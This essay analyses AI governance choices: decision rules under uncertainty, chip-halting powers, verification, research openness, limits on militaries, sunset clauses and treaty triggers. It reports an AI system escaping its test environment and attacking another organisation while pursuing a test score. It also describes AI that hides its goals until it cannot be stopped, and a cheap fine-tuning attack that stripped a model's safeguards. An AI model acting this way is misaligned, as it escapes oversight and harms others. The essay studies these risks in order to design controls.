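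If the government would tolerate only 12%, no policy is good enough across the whole range. Officials might then ask which policy is good enough over the largest part of it. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that measuring parts of the range this way reintroduces the kind of probabilities that were supposed to be unavailable, although they think there may be an answer.

Analysts can help people choose without settling the probabilities. In a study of climate policy, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, technology subsidies and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions representing plausible futures, then mapped which probabilities would favour which policy. A similar map for AI controls would let people see whether their disagreement about probabilities affected the choice.

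### A half measure that fails at both tasks

Moderate controls have done well here, as in the earlier three-policy example, only because they are assumed to work. Suppose instead that they leave a total risk of 28% if alignment is hard and 22% if it is easy. This could happen if the licensing office missed most hidden projects but was still easy for a president to capture.

Moderate controls now have an expected risk of 22 + 6*p*. They beat strict controls only if *p* is below about 0.13, and light controls only if *p* is above about 0.89, so they are never the best choice. A government would do better to toss a coin between light and strict controls, for an average risk of 19% in the hard case and 15% in the easy one.

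After this change, maximin favours strict controls, because their worst-case risk is 25%, compared with 30% and 28% for the other options. Under minimax regret, moderate and strict controls tie, each with a maximum regret of 20 points. If the risk under moderate controls in the hard case were 27% instead of 28%, minimax regret would favour them outright, even though they still wouldn't be best at any probability.

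For a committee with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8, maximality rules out moderate controls because light controls beat them at every probability in that range. If the range extends to 0.95, neither alternative beats moderate controls at every probability, so maximality permits them. E-admissibility still excludes them because they are not the best option at any probability. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast these rules in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, and moderate controls show what can go wrong when people compare options only in pairs.

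A compromise between strict and weak controls may still carry most of both risks. An inspectorate, for example, might create most of the political danger of strict controls, while the few projects it missed might pose most of the danger from AI. Negotiators may still like the compromise because each side gets something. Its supporters need evidence about the specific policy, such as how many hidden projects a trial inspection finds and whether a court can overrule the inspectors.

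### Limits that are not about probabilities

Like expected value, these rules leave out rights, such as a right not to live under mass surveillance. A reviewer in the magazine America raised a similar objection to Sunstein's work on risk, arguing that it undercuts people's rights to knowledge, consent and life, partly because he would sometimes withhold information about pollution from people who might react irrationally.

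A government could protect a right by treating it as a fixed constraint, first discarding every policy that violates it and then choosing the best of the rest. Similarly, Sunstein reports that in experiments on distributing goods, most participants wanted to maximise overall well-being, but only if nobody fell below a decent minimum.

If strict controls in the original example required mass surveillance, the constraint would exclude them. This would add no risk if *p* were below 0.68, because moderate controls would be better anyway. It would add 2.6 percentage points of risk if *p* were 0.8, and 7 points if alignment were certainly hard. If the catastrophe were extinction, those 7 points would mean an expected 560 million more deaths among people now alive.

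One argument for accepting that cost is that officials would make the estimates. The risk of extinction will never be zero, so officials could always invoke an exception for it. A right that officials can override by their own calculations offers little protection against them. The harm of surveillance is also certain and falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong, while the benefit depends on a disputed guess. Finally, people can follow a fixed constraint even when they can't agree on probabilities, which is when they most need a rule.

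The case for letting extinction override the constraint is that people must be alive to benefit from a right to privacy. Bengio argues that if humanity loses control of a superintelligence, it won't matter which political system anyone preferred, because "We all lose." He was writing about rivalry between the United States and China, but the argument also applies to rights. He regards people's future well-being and liberty as human rights too, so protecting privacy without exception could sacrifice other rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also lets governments suspend the right to privacy, as far as strictly necessary, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, though they may never suspend the bans on torture and slavery.

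The argument for an override is strong if surveillance would prevent a large and well-established risk that milder measures couldn't, and if that benefit outweighs the extra risk of tyranny. A government could require a minimum fall in total risk, such as 5 percentage points, before allowing an override. But people whose probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.8 would probably disagree about whether a policy met that requirement.

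Haggstrom's demand for consent applies to controls as well as to superintelligence. Bengio said in September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". That can't mean giving every country a veto, because a single refusal could then let the race continue, and most people haven't agreed to the race either.

Voting is more promising, especially when a set of probabilities permits several policies. If voters' probabilities were spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.8, about 62% would prefer the original moderate controls, 21% light ones and 17% strict ones. A majority could still vote to violate a minority's rights, so there is still a case for constraints.

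People also disagree about who should have to prove what. In the same speech, Bengio said that developers must demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. Developers create the risk and know the most about their models. By the same reasoning, a government that wants new surveillance powers should have to show that nobody could use them to entrench its rule. Bengio listed concentrated power as one of three global threats.

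When probability estimates range widely, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Suppose a policy stays in place unless another is better at every probability from 0.1 to 0.8. If light controls are already in place, nobody can justify replacing them, because moderate controls are better only above 0.25 and strict ones only above about 0.48. If strict controls are in place, nobody can justify replacing those either. If the range were 0.3 to 0.6, moderate controls would be better than both light and strict ones at every probability, so they could replace either.

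Putting the burden of proof on developers also has little effect unless somebody can stop a developer who fails to meet it. If officials must first prove that the power to stop developers is safe, and they can't, development continues by default.

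## Can controls be designed to lower both risks?

Governments would face an easier choice if they could stop dangerous AI projects with powers that were hard for anyone to use against critics. To lower both risks, a safeguard has to help people find or stop dangerous work and leave somebody outside the government able to resist. Most safeguards do one of these better than the other, and some interfere with each other.

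### Separating the regulator from the developer

Carlsmith's separation of regulator and developer is probably the easiest safeguard to adopt, since other industries already use it. The regulator could refuse unsafe systems, but officials who captured it would have no AI of their own. The most likely failure is a private deal in which a company gets quick approvals and officials get special access to its models. If the regulator had to publish its reasons for every decision, rival companies and courts could at least look for favouritism.

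Governments can also share information about AI risk more widely than the power to control AI. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* points out that only a very powerful regulator could halt AI development completely, whereas information about whether AI is on a dangerous path can be shared freely. Parliaments, universities and foreign governments could receive the same warnings, even if only a few officials could act on them.

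*5 Plan A scenarios* considers putting advanced AI development at one shared site. Monitoring would be easy there, but countries would struggle to settle disputes, and whoever physically controlled the site would hold something extremely valuable. The site would also be a single point of failure if the AI were misaligned.

### Splitting the power to halt chips

Splitting the power to halt chips among several parties makes it harder for one of them to abuse it, but how much harder depends on the voting rule. Suppose three parties can vote to halt a project. Each has an independent 80% chance of recognising a real danger in time, and a 5% chance of wanting to halt a safe project, by mistake or out of malice.

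| Rule | Chance of halting a dangerous project in time | Chance of halting a safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Any one party can halt it | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Two must agree | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 51.2% | 0.01% |

Someone who thinks a single uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone will want the first rule, and someone who mainly fears abuse will want one of the others. A compromise is to let any one party order a halt of a few days but require a second party's agreement to extend it. The figures are also too optimistic if the parties are allies who rely on the same intelligence and make the same mistakes.

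The power to halt AI chips is most dangerous when its holder is exempt, because a government that could stop everyone else's chips while its own kept running would have a monopoly on advanced AI. Plan A therefore makes the two leading countries vulnerable to each other. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If the deal collapsed, both sides would destroy the new chips and fall back on smaller stockpiles that roughly preserved the old balance of power.

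Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains why so much depends on this threat. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while software progress pauses. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

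The other side might then have only days to detect a violation and respond. To stop the violator from quickly rebuilding, it would have to destroy factories and robots as well as data centres, and by then these would make up most of both sides' economies. Forethought doubts that leaders would go through with such an attack. A third power would also make enforcement harder. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to rely on China to stop a European violation, and China and Europe might be working together.

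Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that deliberately vulnerable data centres could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence can rely on radar to detect a missile launch, but experts might argue for days about whether a training run was dangerous. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the data centres' destruction without human approval. That would remove human hesitation, but it would also give AI systems control of weapons before anyone was sure the systems were aligned.

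### Checking compliance without exposing content

Verifying that data centres comply with an agreement lowers misalignment risk by making the agreement enforceable, and it does less political harm if inspectors learn only whether the rules were kept. Harack thinks a serious effort could make this kind of verification possible within a few years. Data centres would install narrow-purpose monitoring hardware, and both countries would vet a separate data centre that analysed the results without revealing private information.

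Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, describes a similar idea for personal data in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The data would stay with its owner, and the government would send in an AI auditor that would answer one permitted question, such as whether the person was a terrorist, and then delete itself. His interviewer asked whether a would-be dictator could get around the protection. Kokotajlo replied that governments already collect a lot of data, and that he wants to limit what they do with it, not help them collect more.

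His reply is reasonable for data that governments already have, but a legislature should be warier of new data collection that depends on such a tool. Whoever chooses the permitted questions could add one about political opinions. Narrow questions also protect privacy but reduce safety somewhat, since an auditor checking for a forbidden training run might miss a danger that nobody thought to ask about.

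### Opening research and sharing access

*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, proposes publishing nearly all the code, algorithms and experiments of leading developers. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would stay in secure data centres. These centres could send out only about one megabyte of data a second, and a copy of everything they sent would be public. Anyone could buy computing time there and study unfinished models on the same terms as the companies' researchers.

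Making all AI research public could lower misalignment risk by letting many more people look for flaws. Companies would also have less reason to race, because rivals could immediately copy any new method. Today, for example, a company might adopt a kind of AI whose reasoning humans can't read, for fear that a competitor will do so first. If everyone's research were public, the company could see that no competitor was trying.

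Openness also makes it harder to entrench power. Smaller companies could catch up, and outsiders could trace how a political bias got into a model. If a company complained that regulators were punishing it for its politics, a court could look at the same technical evidence as the regulators.

The main disadvantage is that a hidden project could also read the research. The table combines estimates from *AI 2040 transparency plan* and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* for three levels of openness.

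| Design | Algorithmic progress that leaks | All AI progress a hidden project could use | Safety-relevant information the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | 67% | 38% | 90% |
| Research stays inside a secure site, which releases redacted reports | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Researchers and auditors stay inside and send out almost nothing | 14% | 7% | 0% |

Even full openness leaks only about two thirds of algorithmic progress, because much of the training data stays secret. Compared with redacted reports, it raises the share of all progress that reaches a hidden project by 14 percentage points, and the share of relevant information that reaches the public by 50 points. The planners think bad regulation is a bigger danger than hidden projects, so they prefer full openness. But the figures are rough guesses by people who say they aren't security experts, and nobody can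 take back a published algorithm. A government unsure about the trade-off could start with redacted reports and publish more later.

Openness might also discourage some safety work. A company might avoid tests whose published results could embarrass it, or wait for competitors to pay for research that it could then copy. Public funding for safety research would help with the second problem but not the first.

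*Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the AI evaluation group METR, favours full openness but predicts that governments will settle for audits by independent organisations. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with such audits, though the public would have to trust that neither companies nor governments had corrupted the auditors.

*AI-enabled coups* recommends different rules for access to finished models depending on their abilities, because some abilities are dangerous no matter who has them. Most people would be able to use AI that gives strategic advice, so that one party can't outplan all the others. AI that finds security flaws would go first to the people who protect critical systems. Weapons research would stay restricted, but several branches of government would oversee it.

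A ban on downloading models would not prevent all misuse. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through its own customisation service, using ten examples, for less than 20 cents. He would allow downloads but have chips record training and limit the computing power available for unverified work. That would preserve wider access, but whoever set the chips' limits would gain some of the power that open models were supposed to spread.

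### Limiting what leaders and armies can do with AI

Rules that bind only companies leave out the people most able to seize a country. The EU's AI Act, for instance, doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If companies faced strict controls and the army faced none, a president could move the most dangerous work into a military laboratory.

*AI-enabled coups* proposes rules to address both risks. Developers should train AI to obey the law and to refuse to plant hidden loyalties in its successors. Different teams should control different stages of development, and several people should review the code. Developers should also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places, so that auditors can tell if someone has altered the model. These measures must constrain the chief executive as well as junior engineers.

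The report recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers whose systems come from different developers, so that one compromised model can't control every weapon. Different officers could command separate groups of autonomous weapons, or several people could be required to approve orders to a large group. The report also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that people should have an off switch that works whatever the AI does.

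Many of these measures lower both risks. An auditor looking for loyalty to a president may also find a goal that nobody intended, and an off switch could stop either a coup or a misaligned system. Using several developers is less clearly beneficial, because each one might produce a misaligned model. Extra approvals would slow an army down, so generals would probably ask for exceptions in a crisis. According to the report, a powerful leader might remove many of the protections before attempting a coup, but couldn't remove all of them alone. For example, a supplier could build the terms of its contract into the software.

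### How far would Plan A spread power?

Plan A combines public research, many competing companies and a mutual power to halt chips. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the planners forecast that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute.

That forecast assumes that governments adopt the plan. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the authors put the chance of that at roughly 5–20%, and he gave about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments do adopt it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by another of the planners, reports a colleague's estimate that the deal has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. The same planner puts the chance that a hidden project overtakes it, or is on course to, at about 20%.

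The planner also gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, compared with 50% for a ten-year slowdown that relies only on harsh compute caps and 20% for no slowdown. On these guesses, moving from the crude slowdown to the well-run one adds 45 percentage points, more than the 30 gained by moving from no slowdown to the crude one. The 95% assumes the path in the scenario, though, so it is little help in judging what happens if the deal breaks down.

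Having companies in several countries wouldn't guarantee people a choice. Alexander points out that the American government could order foreign companies to block American users, and that these companies generally comply. Friedman adds that AI could concentrate more power in China's ruling party even if no country dominated the world.

Plan A would also strengthen China relative to the United States. According to figures Forethought cites, China's compute would rise from a tenth of America's to more than half by 2040. If the deal then failed and neither side destroyed its chips, China would be more likely to win a race, which Forethought thinks would probably produce a single global dictator. Forethought still judges that the plan lowers the risk of AI takeover much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance.

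### The nearby plan

The strongest objection to such plans is the LessWrong commenter's point that a slightly different version of each would keep the controls but give the power to whoever runs them. Governments that distrusted one another could still agree to shut out everyone else, and the commenter doubted that voters would stop them.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* also describes a less open version, in which research would stay inside secure sites and the public would see only redacted reports. American and Chinese auditors could still check that both countries were keeping the deal, so the two governments could drop full openness without losing what each needs to know about the other. The plan acknowledges that openness would not stop governments from planting hidden loyalties if the United States and China colluded to keep secrets from everyone else.

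Kokotajlo responds that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a government could corrupt any rival plan too. He told 80,000 Hours that power would be less concentrated under Plan A than under the alternatives his team considered, though not less concentrated than it is today. He also said that openness and the absence of a monopoly would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator.

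His answer works as a reply to people who would let the race continue, because the race doesn't protect against a powerful president either. It works less well as a reply to people who prefer milder controls, which would give a corrupt government less to capture.

The choice depends on how likely governments are to remove the safeguards. Suppose a full plan would lower misalignment risk by 10 percentage points and the risk of entrenched control by 2, while a version without safeguards would lower the first by 10 but raise the second by 15. Ignoring delay, trying the plan reduces expected harm if the chance of ending up with the stripped version is below about 71% at a badness ratio *r* of 1, or below about 41% at an *r* of 2. The objection can therefore be strong enough to reject some plans, though not all, even when the removal of safeguards isn't certain.

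Designers can make a control harder to turn to authoritarian use by choosing safeguards that the control needs in order to work. Zero data retention is a weak safeguard in this respect, because inspections would work just as well without it. A rule that American chips run only with codes from a court, a foreign government and an independent agency would be stronger, since a president who cut out the court would also stop the chips. The president might still replace the judges or order engineers to build chips that don't need the codes, but either step would take time and other people would notice.

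### Do sunset clauses and courts work?

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless legislators renew it. Renewal can be easy, as it was with the Patriot Act, but it isn't automatic. After the September 2001 attacks, Canada gave its authorities powers, set to expire after five years, to detain terrorism suspects without charge and to compel testimony. The clause worked in 2007 because the opposition had enough votes to defeat a minority government's request for an extension. The powers lapsed, but a later government with a majority brought them back in 2013.

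Courts have a similarly mixed record. In 2004 Britain's highest court ruled that detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial violated human rights law. Parliament had renewed the detention power twice, but after the ruling it let the power lapse. It replaced detention with "control orders", a less severe special power that let the government restrict where suspects could go and whom they could meet.

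South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, requires a 60% vote for every extension after the first, and lets courts rule on whether the emergency is valid. During the pandemic, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under a different law. A minister could extend it by a month at a time, and it lasted just over two years. This suggests that a limit on government powers over AI should cover every law that officials could use for the same purpose.

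Sunset clauses can also weaken a safety control. If chip inspections are due to end in 2032, a company or rival government can prepare to race as soon as they do. A legislature might also fail to renew the inspections at the most dangerous moment. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving each power its own expiry date. Basic inspections might run for ten years, while the power to shut down a data centre would lapse after six months unless renewed. A shutdown may be too urgent to wait for a judge, but a court could review it within days and order compensation if officials had abused their power.

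### What has international inspection achieved?

Inspection has worked well when governments wanted to prove they were keeping an agreement. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. South Africa dismantled the six nuclear weapons it had built, and international inspectors then confirmed that its programme had ended.

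Nuclear inspections have worked less well against governments determined to cheat. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. The programme's full extent came out only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers. In North Korea, inspectors found in 1992 that the government's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. That discovery didn't stop the government from expelling inspectors ten years later and testing a bomb in 2006.

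Agreements can also fail when inspection is working. Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a country is breaking a rule but can't give it a reason to stay in the agreement. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits in its 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew in 2018. *Introducing Plan A* contrasts that deal with the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which held for decades until Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine. The last of those treaties expired in 2026.

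For AI, this supports inspecting undeclared sites and protecting whistleblowers, since visits to registered data centres would miss a project like Iraq's. It also supports planning for a treaty's collapse. If a treaty allowed a huge build-up of chips and then collapsed after ten successful years, the world could be in more danger than if nobody had signed it. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse.

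### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Governments can write harsh measures into law now but have them take effect only if evidence justifies them. Plan A's possible limits on consumer devices work this way, and Alexander notes that they might never be needed without an AI-driven economic boom. This approach avoids some political harm. It could also make a fast response easier because legislators would already have argued about the details.

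A trigger has to describe something that people can observe. When an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the incident would have met a trigger for "an AI system escapes and attacks another organisation". It probably wouldn't have met one for "an AI system tries to seize power", because the system seemed to be trying to score well on a test, and officials could have argued about it for months. Letting a panel with members from the opposition, the courts and other countries decide would make it harder for a leader to invent an emergency, but it would take longer.

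Triggers are weakest against an AI system that hides its goals. Kokotajlo warns that such a system might behave well until nobody could stop it, so the evidence might never appear. Some triggers should therefore depend on what AI can do, such as replacing most AI researchers, rather than on harm it has already done. Some measures are also harder to postpone than others. Forethought argues that governments should limit the growth of chips first, because they can add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy data centres the economy had come to rely on.

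An agreement should also specify what evidence would end the restrictions. Otherwise officials could keep citing the original danger long after researchers had dealt with it.

### Questions for any proposed control

- Which dangerous AI projects would this stop that a milder measure would miss?
- Who gains power from it, and who outside their command could stop them from abusing it?
- Does it bind the army, the intelligence agencies and the government's own AI projects?
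- Could officials remove the safeguards and keep the control, either directly or by using another law?
- What would inspectors learn about ordinary users, and could they check compliance with less?
- What evidence starts and ends the harshest measures, and who decides whether it has arrived?
- If the arrangement collapsed in ten years, would the world be safer than if nobody had tried it?
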